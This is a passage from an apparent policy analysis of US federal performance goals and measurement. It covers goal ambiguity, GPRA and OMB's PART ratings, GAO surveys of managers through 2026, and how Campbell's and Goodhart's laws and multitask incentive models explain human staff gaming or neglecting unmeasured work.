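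This is a serious problem for the idea that officials can make a goal specific without changing it. If Congress passed the law because it hadn't settled the question, the agency settles it by picking any number. Defenders of the performance laws can reply that somebody has to decide how long the form is, and that a published target at least lets Congress see the decision and object. That seems right, but it is an argument for openness about who decided, and defenders who make it concede that the agency has done more than clarify the goal.

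Vague goals also leave room for judgment. The working paper *Bureaucracy vs. Democracy* argues that so-called clear law stops responsible people from making trade-offs, balancing competing interests and learning by trial and error. Its main objection is to rules that dictate the details of implementation, which an agency can avoid by specifying the result and leaving the method open. But officials sometimes have to weigh one result against another. If an applicant's service records burned in a fire, for example, a claims officer can decide quickly on little evidence or spend months looking for witnesses. Exact targets for speed and accuracy, written for ordinary claims, would push her toward a choice that nobody had thought through for this case.

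Keeping related tasks in one agency can also mean accepting some ambiguity about priorities. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, used to lease offshore tracts to oil companies, regulate their drilling and collect the government's revenue. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the department split it up, saying its missions conflicted. Carrigan found some support for that view. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 48 on PART results, against 56 for agencies that did no regulating and 63 for those that only regulated. But confusion about goals explained little of the difference. With controls for funding and political leaning, the combined agencies scored 9.5 points lower than the rest, and also controlling for employees' answers about clarity reduced the gap only to 8.2.

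Splitting an agency can make coordination harder. People who inspect rigs and people who plan new leases need much of the same information about the same companies, and separate government offices coordinated offshore work badly before the government created the Minerals Management Service. Carrigan built a formal model to work out when the gains from coordination outweigh the harm from ambiguity.

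### Carrigan's model of competing missions

A politician wants to prevent a large oil spill and to collect a certain amount of revenue. She can give both goals to one agency or one goal to each of two agencies. Her payoff is α if only spill prevention succeeds, 1 − α if only revenue collection succeeds, 1 + δ if both succeed, and zero if neither does. α is between 0 and 1 and reflects which goal she prefers, while δ is positive and is the extra value she gets from achieving both.

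An agency splits a fixed budget between two goals. Outside conditions, such as the oil price, are good for each goal half the time and bad otherwise. A goal fails if its conditions are bad; if they are good, its chance of success equals its share of the budget. The correlation between the two goals' conditions is ρ. In real life, these conditions can move in opposite directions. In 1997 and 1998, for example, interest in deepwater drilling led to record lease sales, which brought in money but also gave the regulators harder wells to oversee.

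The agencies in the model are loyal and do whatever they think the politician would want. They differ only in what they know and what they can do:

- **A combined agency** sees the conditions for both goals before it spends anything, and can move the whole budget to a goal that is within reach. But it doesn't know α for certain, and this uncertainty is the goal ambiguity in the model.
- **Two separate agencies** have no need to know α, because each has only one goal. But the politician must divide the budget before anyone sees the conditions, and the agencies can't move money between them.

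The combined agency has a guess at α and a degree of confidence c in that guess, from 1/2 (no idea) to 1 (certain). Its working estimate is

μ = c × guess + (1 − c) × (1 − guess)

When conditions are good for both goals, it spends this share of the budget on preventing a spill:

r = 1/2 + (2μ − 1) / 2δ

With two agencies, the politician knows her own α and gives the spill-prevention agency

r = 1/2 + (2α − 1) / (δ(1 + ρ))

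Both formulas apply as long as the answer lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the politician cares mostly about spills (α = 0.9), values success on both goals highly (δ = 2), and faces unrelated conditions (ρ = 0). With these invented numbers, Carrigan's equations give the following results.

| Arrangement | Share spent on preventing spills when conditions favor both goals | Politician's expected payoff |
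|---|---|---|
| One agency that knows she prefers preventing spills | 70% | 0.52 |
| One agency with no idea which she prefers | 50% | 0.50 |
| Two agencies | 90% | 0.455 |
| One agency that is certain she prefers revenue | 30% | 0.44 |

A combined agency with no idea what the politician wants hedges by splitting the budget evenly, which leaves her slightly worse off. It still does better than two separate agencies, which waste money whenever conditions favor only one goal. The combined agency's advantage depends on conditions being hard to predict. If good conditions for one goal always came with good conditions for the other (ρ = 1), the politician could divide the budget just as well in advance. Two agencies would then do as well as a combined agency that knew her wishes perfectly, and better than one that had any doubt about them.

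The last row of the table shows that if an agency is confidently wrong about which goal matters more, making it less sure can help. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), the published version of the model, reaches the same odd conclusion. In the table's example, doubt would raise the payoff from 0.44 to 0.50, but telling the agency the truth would raise it to 0.52, so deliberate vagueness only makes sense when the politician can't or won't say what she wants. The model is therefore a good defense of combining missions and tolerating the resulting ambiguity, but a much weaker defense of writing vague goals.

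The model also leaves out much about real agencies, which answer to both Congress and the president, can't always shift money freely, and may have preferences of their own. An agency that likes working with oil companies, for example, might use its freedom to neglect inspections, which would weaken the case for combining the missions.

### Which kinds of ambiguity to remove

Evaluative ambiguity is the best candidate for agencies trying to improve performance by clarifying their goals. Chun and Rainey linked it to worse scores on all four of their performance measures without relying on PART, and Jung found that programs and agencies with more output measures also did worse. An agency that reports only how many claims it decided can usually add a measure of how many it decided correctly without a change in the law. Any improvement is likely to be modest, though. In Jung's program data, the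 simple correlation between output measures and the overall rating was only −0.07, and the link became clearer only after controlling for other factors.

Missing targets have the strongest statistical link with performance, and the goal-setting experiments support it, but this link is also the one most likely to result from how the ratings were made. Adding targets makes sense when people already agree on the outcome and staff can influence it. For basic research, or for a question that Congress deliberately left open, a precise target may be no more than a guess. The evidence for adding yearly steps to a long-term goal is weaker, but doing so takes little effort and rarely changes what the goal means.

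The number of goals an agency has seems to matter less than whether they conflict. Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programs perform worse largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Their staff are also less sure how their work connects to the agency's priorities. An agency with conflicting duties needs someone with the authority to decide which comes first, and in which circumstances. Even then, the lower-ranked duty may suffer. The Forest Service favored timber production over its other duties and reinforced that choice through hiring and training. This gave its scattered rangers a clear purpose, but the law also required them to protect wildlife.

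Directive ambiguity was associated with lower scores on all four of Chun and Rainey's measures, but only Congress can rewrite a vague statute, and it may have left the agency discretion on purpose. The agency can only choose an interpretation and say openly that it has done so. There is no good evidence that simplifying mission statements improves performance when they are merely hard to read.

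## How agencies turned mandates into measures, and who used them

GPRA requires agencies to publish a plan, so an agency that has to interpret a vague statute must also publish its interpretation. Officials usually get from the statute to a number in steps: a mission, a strategic goal for several years, a goal for the next year or two, a measure and a target. At each step they leave something out, often for a good reason. The omissions add up, and an agency can reach its target without learning whether it has done what Congress asked.

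### From the statute to the target

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 promises every worker safe and healthful conditions "so far as possible". OSHA enforces the act as part of the Department of Labor, whose mission includes the duty to "improve working conditions". OSHA's *Worker Safety* (2020), an action plan for one of the department's priority goals, turned part of that duty into a target for trenches, which can collapse on workers.

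| Step | What officials chose | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Safe and healthful conditions for every worker, "so far as possible" | Nothing yet |
| Mission | "Improve working conditions" | The promise to every worker |
| Problem | Injuries and deaths from trenching and excavation | Illnesses and all other dangers |
| Measure | Trenching hazards abated (corrected) through inspections and advice | Whether anyone gets hurt, and sites that OSHA never reaches |
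| Target | 12 percent more than in fiscal 2017 by September 30, 2021 | How many hazards remain |

OSHA can't inspect every workplace, so it has to concentrate on some dangers. Its strategic plan in the late 1990s aimed to reduce injuries in five industries and three types of injury or illness, according to ISHN's *OSHA sets 25 goals for the next six years*. OSHA's switch from measuring injuries to measuring hazards is harder to defend than this selective focus, though it made the work easy to count. Field staff enter the hazards in a database, and OSHA adds up the entries from federal inspections, state inspections and consultations, as OSHA's *Worker Safety* (2021) explains.

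An earlier version of the goal asked for a 10 percent increase by September 2019. That year employers abated 2,710 trenching hazards, against a target of 2,572, the trade publication Safety News Alert reported. Beating the target didn't necessarily mean that trench work had become safer, because the count rises both when inspectors work harder and when builders dig a greater number of dangerous trenches. If every trench were safe, inspectors would find nothing to correct and OSHA would miss its target.

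The mine safety agency, in the same department, set a target for injuries instead. It aimed to cut the rate of reportable injuries from powered haulage equipment, the main cause of miners' injuries, by 10 percent a year, according to StratNavApp, a website that reposts strategic plans. The agency counted injuries per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time workers work in a year, so the rate wouldn't fall just because mines closed. It also used a rolling five-year average, which reduces the effect of chance. The goal left out lung disease and injuries with other causes, but a miner would recognize it as a measure of safety.

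Oregon's workplace safety agency used both kinds of measure. In Oregon OSHA's *FY 2025 Annual Performance Plan*, one target was to reduce the rate of injuries and illnesses that keep people off work or change their duties, from 2.2 to 2.0 per 100 workers. Another was to identify at least 869 severe chemical hazards. The plan adds "(and therefore corrected)" after "identified", so it assumes correction, the step that matters most to workers. But with both numbers, officials can at least see whether injuries fall as inspectors find more hazards. Oregon OSHA's *FY 2026 Annual Performance Plan* kept the injury target at 2.0 and placed it under a strategic goal to reduce serious injuries "and the risks that lead to them".

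Oregon's 2025 plan also shows that a number doesn't always make a goal precise. Staff were to engage "appropriate or applicable partnerships 100% of the time" when making policy and rules. Since the staff decide which partnerships are appropriate, almost any amount of engagement would probably meet the target.

A goal from the early years of GPRA has a similar problem. The Labor Department's mission also includes advancing "opportunities for profitable employment", and in 2000 the department ran a job-listing website called America's Job Bank. The department planned to raise the number of new employers registered with the site from 51,000 to 60,000, and reported 66,563. That figure doesn't measure how many people found work through the site. It is also unclear which employers were counted, because the goal refers to new employers, while the indicator refers to employers "maintaining a formal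 relationship" with the site. A company that registered once and never returned might count under the first wording but not the second.

### Why agencies ended up measuring outputs

An agency only partly controls the outcomes it promises. Trench deaths depend on how much construction is going on and how careful builders are, as well as on OSHA. The Harvard management scholar Robert Behn, in *Why Measure Performance?* (2003), argues that a fair evaluation must compare what happened with what would have happened if the agency had done nothing. Officials can't look up what would have happened in a database, but they can count inspections and corrected hazards. If they are judged on those counts, nobody will blame them when a building boom leads to more trench deaths.

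Managers have another reason for caution. Behn points out that when people disagree about what an agency is for, critics can use its data to attack it for missing objectives it wasn't pursuing. So the safest number for managers to publish is often one that describes the agency's own work.

Agencies differed a lot in how many of their managers had outcome measures. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2001) describes a 2000 survey of federal managers in which half said they had output measures to a great or very great extent, and 44 percent said the same of outcome measures. At NASA and the housing department, 63 percent of managers reported having outcome measures to that extent, compared with 17 percent at the agency that then ran Medicare. According to GAO's *Federal Programs* (2026), auditors still often find programs that focus on the money they spend or the number of people they serve, and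 don't know whether those people's lives improved.

Basic research is the hardest case because nobody can say in advance what a project will discover or when. Agencies told the panel behind the National Academies' *Implementing the Government Performance and Results Act for Research* that GPRA's annual reports didn't suit such work. Agency representatives feared that researchers would feel pressure to produce "extra" publications to have something to show each year. The National Science Foundation was trying a different method, evaluating a third of its research portfolio each year so that each project came up every three years. The panel recommended three-year plans and targets for basic research, but wanted agencies to keep annual goals for management and for short-term objectives in applied research.

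Three years is a compromise, since some discoveries take decades to prove useful. After three years, reviewers can judge little beyond the quality of the work and whether it is making progress, and they need to be experts to do so. The congressional and White House staff who oversaw the agencies wanted to know how agencies ensured that these experts were objective and competent. A measure based on experts' opinions would count as subjective, and so as ambiguous, on Chun and Rainey's scale of evaluative ambiguity, but for basic research Congress may still learn more from it than from a precise count of papers.

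GPRA's timetable made it hard for agencies to learn from their results. The law tied each plan and report to a particular year's budget, so an agency often had to set new goals before it knew how it had done on the old ones. In November 2000, for example, one agency was starting its plan for 2002 and had not yet finished its report on 2000.

Some congressional committees wanted to see an agency's research programs as a whole, while others wanted the details of each one. When one agency changed its accounts to connect its GPRA reports more closely to its budget, a committee told it to go back to the familiar format. The panel also found that agencies had not yet seen Congress use their reports to decide their budgets. Such an agency has little reason to struggle to develop a good outcome measure when an easy output measure will satisfy the law.

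### How PART rated programs, and who objected

OMB created PART in 2002 partly to make sure that performance information affected budgets. Since results counted for only half of a program's rating, high scores elsewhere could make up for weak results. Suppose a program scored 100 for design, 80 for planning, 90 for management and 40 for results. Its overall score would be

0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 66

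OMB called programs that scored at least 85 "effective", those from 70 to 84 "moderately effective", those from 50 to 69 "adequate", and the rest "ineffective". This program would be "adequate", although it earned less than half of the points for results. In an early review of PART, GAO found that OMB had rated almost half of the programs "results not demonstrated", the label it gave programs without acceptable measures or data.

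An OMB examiner had to decide what a program was for before she could decide whether a measure was acceptable. Suppose Congress funds job training both to put as many people as possible into work and to help people whom employers rarely hire. Under PART, OMB asked for an efficiency measure, and the obvious one is the cost of each job found. By that measure, a program that trains people who would soon find work anyway looks better than one that takes on people with prison records. The measure therefore favors the first aim, although Congress never chose between the two.

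Beryl Radin, a scholar of public administration, made this kind of objection in *Challenging the Performance Movement* (2006), arguing that PART imposed a single approach on very different programs and gave efficiency more weight than values such as fairness. Donald Moynihan, a public management scholar, doubted that the facts could determine a program's rating. He gave graduate students PART assessments to examine, and they reached different but logical conclusions about the same program's performance and funding.

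GAO's review supported part of the criticism. GAO found that OMB's staff interpreted the guidance inconsistently and that a single rating did not suit programs with several purposes well. OMB also sometimes replaced the goals and measures that agencies had developed under GPRA. Replacing them matters because GPRA requires agencies to consult Congress and other interested groups on their strategic plans, whereas PART's examiners worked for the president.

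OMB could defend itself the way an agency that publishes a target could, by arguing that someone has to choose and that outsiders can at least see the choice. This defense works well for programs with an agreed purpose, such as mailing checks on time. But where Congress wrote a compromise into the law, a single score hides the dispute over the program's purpose. Radin and Moynihan seem right about those programs, but their objections don't show that OMB was wrong to ask for evidence.

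PART also probably influenced managers less than its designers had hoped. *Government Performance* (Steinhardt, 2008), a GAO official's testimony to the Senate, describes a survey in which only 23 percent of federal managers knew any details of PART. Among those who did, 26 percent said that managers used its results to make decisions, and 14 percent thought that it improved performance.

### What federal managers told GAO

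GAO surveyed managers seven times between 1997 and 2020 about what performance information they had and how they used it. As agencies began carrying out GPRA, the share of managers who had performance measures for their programs rose from 76 percent in 1997 to 84 percent in 2000. Managers who had measures did not always use them. The figures below, from GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021), show the percentage of managers who answered "to a great extent" or "to a very great extent." The first four rows include only managers who had performance information.

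| Use of performance information | 1997 | 2000 | 2003 | 2007 | 2013 | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating resources | 60 | 51 | 59 | 55 | 57 | 53 | 61 |
| Adopting new approaches or changing how work is done | 65 | 50 | 55 | 51 | 53 | 46 | 60 |
| Identifying problems to address | – | – | – | 57 | 62 | 58 | 68 |
| Sharing effective approaches with others | – | – | – | 43 | 45 | 40 | 56 |
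| Managers above them base changes to the program on it | 17 | 16 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 42 |

GAO also combined 11 questions into an index from 1 ("no extent") to 5 ("very great extent"). The index fell from 3.46 in 2007 to 3.41 in 2013 and 3.39 in 2017, then rose to 3.64 in 2020. Scores rose at 16 of the 24 agencies between 2017 and 2020 and did not clearly change at the other eight.

For more than 20 years, agencies produced more measures, but managers didn't make much more use of them. Use then rose noticeably, though the rise looks smaller when measured from 1997. In 2020, managers used performance information to allocate resources about as often as they had in 1997, and to change how work is done slightly less often. The last row shows the clearest long-term gain, from 17 to 42 percent, with most of the increase after 2017.

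The figures also depend on which managers are counted. In its 2001 report, GAO put the share who used performance information to allocate resources in 2000 at 43 percent, not 51. The gap is almost exactly what we would expect if the lower figure includes managers who had no measures at all. Comparing 43 percent from one report with 61 percent from the other would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

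All these figures rely on managers' descriptions of their own behavior. A manager who knows she ought to use data may say she does, and GAO didn't check the answers against actual decisions. The response rate also fell, from about 70 percent of eligible managers in 2000 to around two-thirds in 2017, according to FEDweek, and 56 percent in 2020, when only 27 percent responded at the Justice Department. GAO adjusted its estimates for differences in who responded, but it could adjust only for characteristics it knew, such as agency and age.

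GAO didn't investigate why use rose in 2020. Possible reasons are that the Evidence Act was new, agencies had offered more training, and the survey took place in the first year of the covid pandemic, when many managers had to watch their programs more closely than usual. In July 2026 GAO was still citing the 2020 survey, so we don't know whether the increase lasted.

Managers' answers suggest that data-driven reviews, the regular meetings at which leaders go through progress toward an agency's main goals, may encourage the use of performance information. Only 42 percent of managers were familiar with the reviews, but among those who were, use was much higher in programs that were more subject to them.

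| Extent to which reviews covered the manager's program | Average use index |
|---|---|
| None | 3.21 |
| Small | 3.10 |
| Moderate | 3.59 |
| Great | 3.97 |
| Very great | 4.33 |

The pattern is consistent with people preparing for meetings where their boss will ask about the numbers. But the same managers answered both sets of questions, so those enthusiastic about data may have given high answers throughout. Leaders may also choose to review programs that already have good data. The reviews probably help, but the gap between the top and bottom rows probably overstates their effect.

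Clarity also seems to matter. GAO used a regression to compare managers' answers to 33 questions about management practices with their scores on the use index. With the other answers held constant, a manager's score was 0.12 higher for each one-point increase in how far she and her staff agreed on the definitions used in their measures. The effect is small and has the same self-report problem, but it fits the earlier evidence that ambiguous measures make it harder to manage well.

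Managers also need the power to act on what they learn from the measures. In 2000, 63 percent of managers said their agencies held managers like them accountable for results to at least a great extent, but only 36 percent said such managers had the decision-making authority they needed. At the Internal Revenue Service, only 15 percent said so. A manager without that authority could study her measures carefully and still be unable to move staff or change a procedure.

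In 2007, only 41 percent of managers said they used performance information to a great extent when developing and managing contracts, work that now includes buying AI systems. This was the lowest figure for any of the nine activities that Steinhardt reported, and it had risen only three points since 2000. Agencies differed widely here too, from 24 percent at the Forest Service to 70 percent at NASA.

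### Why one measure rarely serves every purpose

Another reason measures go unused, according to Behn, is that agencies often choose them before deciding what they are for. He lists eight purposes that public managers have and argues that each needs a different kind of measure. The examples in the last column apply his list to OSHA's trenching work.

| Purpose | What managers need | Example for trenching |
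|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Outcomes, together with costs and outside factors | Injuries, allowing for the amount of construction |
| Control | Inputs that managers can regulate | Whether inspectors follow the required procedure |
| Budget | Outcomes or outputs divided by cost | Hazards corrected per $1,000 |
| Motivate | Outputs, almost in real time, compared with targets | Hazards corrected this week |
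| Promote | Results that citizens understand and care about | Trench deaths this year |
| Celebrate | Significant targets that give people a sense of achievement | A year without a death in one region |
| Learn | Detailed data that reveal surprises | Injuries by depth of trench and size of company |
| Improve | Links between how people work and what results | Whether surprise visits prevent more collapses than training |

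On this view, OSHA's count of hazards was a sensible measure for motivating inspectors, who can see it change from week to week and can influence it, but a poor one for showing Congress whether OSHA protects workers. GPRA encourages people to confuse the two purposes, because agencies publish their goals and anyone can then judge them by those goals. Behn accepts that people can and will use almost any performance measure to evaluate an agency, whatever its managers intended.

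The distinction matters in budgeting. Behn asks whether a city should cut or increase its fire department's budget when the department misses its targets. The department may have a bad chief or lack modern equipment, and the missed targets alone don't show which. To decide, the city has to know why the department is struggling, which requires the kind of detailed data in the "learn" row.

Behn argues from logic and examples and does not test whether agencies do better when they match measures to purposes. Following the argument completely would also take a lot of work, since eight purposes could mean dozens of measures, and Behn recognizes that managers with too many measures may learn nothing from any of them. A practical compromise is to write down the main purpose of each measure before collecting it, and to look for better evidence before using it for anything else.

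### The performance laws in 2026

Congress had some reason to expect from the survey results that regular reviews would make agencies use their measures, but the reviews required by the 2024 Act have started badly. In June 2026 GAO reported that OMB's guidance fully covered only 10 of the act's 15 requirements. OMB had not asked agencies to involve outside organizations that contribute to their goals, and had given no specific role to evaluation officers or chief data officers.

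In a presidential transition year, the guidance also let agencies omit from their reports any results for the previous administration's goals that no longer fit the new administration's priorities. The act contains no such exception. A new administration may have good reasons to drop a goal, but if agencies also stop reporting on it, the public may never learn whether the work succeeded.

GAO looked closely at four agencies, and only the Department of Homeland Security had held a strategic review in 2025. Its staff began preparing before the act became law. State Department officials said they had been busy with a reorganization, and Treasury officials said they had worked on their next strategic plan instead. Officials at the General Services Administration told GAO that OMB had instructed them not to hold a review, but they had no document to show it. Treasury and the General Services Administration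 planned to hold reviews in 2026, while the State Department hadn't set a date. Four agencies can't represent the whole government, but none was new to the process, because GAO picked them from agencies whose strategic reviews it had studied before.

Cross-agency goals were in a similar state. In December 2025, OMB published a President's Management Agenda with eight goals and 30 objectives. When OMB published the budget in April 2026, it didn't identify which of these were the cross-agency priority goals that the law requires, or explain how agencies would achieve them. OMB had also made few updates to Performance.gov. GAO asked OMB twice how it was making sure that the site met the legal standards for federal websites, which include being "designed around user needs", but OMB hadn't answered by June 2026.

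Many people who have worked on cross-agency goals still think the goals are worth having. In a separate June 2026 report, GAO collected the views of 14 former officials and outside specialists. They said the goals did best when senior leaders paid attention, career staff helped design them, and they had funding. Former officials cited the goal of faster infrastructure permits as an example, because it had clear leaders and steady funding. Goals that political appointees wrote without much help from career staff tended to leave agencies unsure what to do. GAO didn't check these accounts, and several participants were describing goals they had led.

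Participants also said that goals for customer service gained momentum over several administrations. But in September 2025 GAO pointed out that OMB had never defined its customer experience goal clearly enough to assess progress. OMB wanted the agencies that deal most with the public to have staff with the necessary skills by the end of fiscal 2024. It didn't specify the skills or explain how it would measure them.

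Agencies have a better record of fixing such problems than OMB. By July 2025, agencies had carried out 51 of the 53 recommendations GAO made to them about the 2010 Act, and GAO had closed the other two. OMB had not finished 18 of the 61 it received. Eleven of those 18 concerned a complete list of federal programs, which the 2010 Act required but the government still didn't have.

Even so, individual programs can make progress. In its July 2026 review, GAO identified 15 federal programs that serve only pregnant women, young children and their families, and found that 12 set goals, collected data and used the data to check whether they were meeting the goals. A separate program, which helps cities detect nuclear terrorism, couldn't properly track its performance in 2019 but had goals, measures and milestones by 2024. These make it possible to notice if the program is failing, but they don't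 yet show that the cities have become better at finding nuclear material.

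## Why rewarding a measure can draw effort away from the goal

A program's goals and milestones show its staff what their superiors will look at. Once promotions, budgets or public embarrassment depend on a number, people have a reason to improve the number whether or not the program gets better.

### Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) stated two "pessimistic laws" about the numbers used to evaluate social programs. The more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples came from Chicago, where people trusted the census figures more than the voting figures, although officials guarded the voting process far more carefully. Campbell thought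 this trust was justified because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had based a political decision on the census.

The share of crimes that police solve, known as the clearance rate, illustrates both laws. Police under pressure to raise the rate could put off recording a complaint until they had solved the crime, which corrupted the indicator. They could corrupt justice as well by helping a burglar get a lighter sentence if he confessed to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he hadn't committed.

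Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each chose the definition of money that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were often in the definitions that central banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a throwaway joke, according to his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018).

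Britain changed its system of monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". Banks that had been under lending limits began to compete for deposits by paying more interest, and deposits grew much faster than incomes. This competition was enough to break the old relationship between deposits and incomes, even without anyone falsifying figures.

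The two laws therefore describe different kinds of damage. Suppose a benefits office starts rewarding staff for fast decisions. Goodhart's law implies that speed will stop being a reliable sign of a well-run office. Campbell's second law implies that the office itself may get worse, because staff rush difficult claims.

FORRT's open-science glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* credits the law's best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", not to Goodhart but to Strathern, who was writing about exam performance in 1997. This wording is too strong. Campbell thought that some important indicators, such as the US cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant to distortion, and he wanted researchers to find out why. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest that people have stretched the law so far that its meaning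 may now be ambiguous.

Neither law came from a worked-out theory. Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal, and Goodhart had only a few observations. To predict when a reward will do harm, and how much, we need a model of the person who responds to it.

### A worker with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained why rewarding a measure can draw effort away from the goal. Their example was a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking in order to teach the basic skills on the test. The usual economic models of pay included only one kind of effort, so they could represent the supporters' argument but not the critics'.

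In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a worker has several tasks, so pay affects which tasks she chooses as well as how hard she works. An employer who wants more effort on one task can reward it or lower the rewards for competing tasks. If nobody can measure the task, the employer can only lower those other rewards.

In symbols, a worker puts effort e₁ into a task that her employer can measure and e₂ into one that the employer can't.

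- **V(e₁, e₂)** is the value of her work to the employer.
- **C(e₁, e₂)** is what the work costs her in time and effort.
- **x = e₁ + noise** is the measure. The noise averages zero and has variance σ².
- **w + bx** is her pay, a fixed wage plus a reward of b for each unit of measured work.
- **r** is how much she dislikes risk.

Her efforts don't affect the fixed wage or the noise, so she chooses them to maximize be₁ − C(e₁, e₂). The employer chooses b to maximize the combined gain to both of them:

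V − C − ½rb²σ²

The last term is the cost of letting her pay depend on luck. If she puts some effort into both tasks, the best reward is

b = (V₁ − V₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

V₁ and V₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as she does more of it, and C₁₂ shows how much doing more of one adds to the burden of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort she takes from the unmeasured task for each unit she adds to the measured one.

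The main result is in the formula's numerator. Suppose another unit of measured work is worth 3 and another unit of unmeasured work is worth 4. If the worker takes half a unit from the unmeasured task for every unit she adds to the measured one, the numerator is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. Ignoring noise, the reward should then be a third of what it would be if the tasks didn't compete. If she takes a whole unit, the numerator is −1, and any positive reward does harm. If instead teaching basic skills made it easier to teach writing, C₁₂ would be negative and the employer should reward test scores more.

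In the most extreme case, a worker only has to divide her time between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and has no preference about how. Any reward for the measured task then makes her abandon the unmeasured one. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no reward for the measured task, even if she doesn't mind risk.

Holmström and Milgrom used this effect to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A homeowner who can't easily judge the quality of the work doesn't want the builder to hurry. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, and their contracts often do reward timely completion. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would cancel a deadline.

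They also cite research finding that electronics companies tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents when sales performance was hard to measure. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) adds that the employees earned fixed wages and the agents earned commissions. These findings fit the model, but they came before it, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

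### An inspectorate with 10 units of effort

An inspectorate has 10 units of effort to divide between the number of inspections, s, and their thoroughness, t. All the numbers in this example are invented. The public value of its work is

√(s × t)

Inspections produce no value unless inspectors both make visits and check things during them. Splitting 10 units of effort evenly between the number of visits and their thoroughness gives a value of √(5 × 5) = 5, the highest possible.

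Now suppose the inspectorate rewards only the number of inspections, and professional habit keeps thoroughness from falling below 1. Inspections rise from 5 to 9, and public value falls from 5 to √(9 × 1) = 3. The chief inspector can truthfully report an 80 percent increase in inspections, even though the same amount of work now produces 40 percent less public value.

The reward might also help by making people work harder. But with thoroughness stuck at 1, the inspectorate would need 25 units of inspections to get public value back to 5, which would raise total effort from 10 to 26.

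**If staff care about the goal**, they give up some of the reward to do better inspections. Suppose they choose the split that maximizes

b × s + √(s × t)

Here b is the reward for each unit of inspections, relative to how much staff care about one unit of public value. Until thoroughness reaches its minimum of 1, staff choose s = 5 + 5b/√(1 + b²), which gives a public value of 5/√(1 + b²).

| Reward (b) | Inspections | Thoroughness | Public value |
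|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 4.85 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.33 or more | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Caring about the goal limits the damage, but a strong enough reward still overwhelms it.

Weakening the reward helps only if staff also care about the work itself. If they do, cutting the reward from 0.75 to 0.25 recovers most of the lost value, because moving a little effort away from an even split does almost no harm. If staff care only about the reward, the same cut achieves nothing, because even a tiny reward for inspections is better than none for thoroughness. The inspectorate would have to remove the reward completely, so that staff had no reason to refuse when their manager asked for an even split.

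That last step requires people to put in 10 units of effort without a reward. Holmström and Milgrom assume that workers will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and may even enjoy it. If workers won't do that much without a reward, removing it could leave the public with few inspections of any kind.

If the inspectorate samples thoroughness, perhaps by sending a second inspector to some of the sites, it can reward both tasks. The effect then depends on the difference between the two rewards. Caring staff who get 0.75 for inspections and 0.5 for thoroughness behave as if they got 0.25 for inspections alone, so public value rises from 4 to 4.85. Staff who care only about the reward still neglect whichever task has the smaller reward, unless the two rewards are equal.

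The inspectorate could avoid this balancing by giving credit only for inspections that would pass a second check, estimating their share from the pass rate in the sample. If the chance of passing is t/10, the expected credit is s × t/10. Rushed work earns 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 and an even split earns 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so even selfish staff choose the even split. *Incentives in Common Agency* describes a related scheme in which monitoring that depends on results can lead a worker to treat competing tasks as complementary. The scheme works only under certain assumptions about the worker's attitude to risk.

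The credit works well because the pass rate in the example measures exactly the thoroughness the public values. If the second inspector checks only whether the paperwork is complete, staff will learn to complete the paperwork. With small samples, careful inspectors can also lose credit through bad luck. Holmström shows that when quality is hard to measure, an employer should weaken the rewards for both quantity and quality, and that it should reward neither if quality cannot be measured at all and the tasks compete directly for time.

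Holmström and Milgrom's other solution is to give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. That might work for an office that both issues licenses and investigates complaints. It is less useful for inspections, because the same person decides how many sites to visit in a day and how long to spend at each.

### Effort diversion, gaming and measurement error

When the inspectorate records a rise from 5 to 9, the public may have gained less than one would expect from those numbers. This can happen for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

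| Problem | What might have happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort diversion | Inspectors really did make more visits, but rushed them | Inspecting some of the sites again |
| Gaming | Inspectors invented visits, or split one visit into two entries | Comparing the entries with travel records or asking the businesses |
| Measurement error | A software fault entered some visits twice | Comparing the database with an independent count |

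Effort diversion is the easiest problem to miss, because an auditor who checks only the records will find every entry correct. Campbell mentions employment offices that rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The placements were real, but staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

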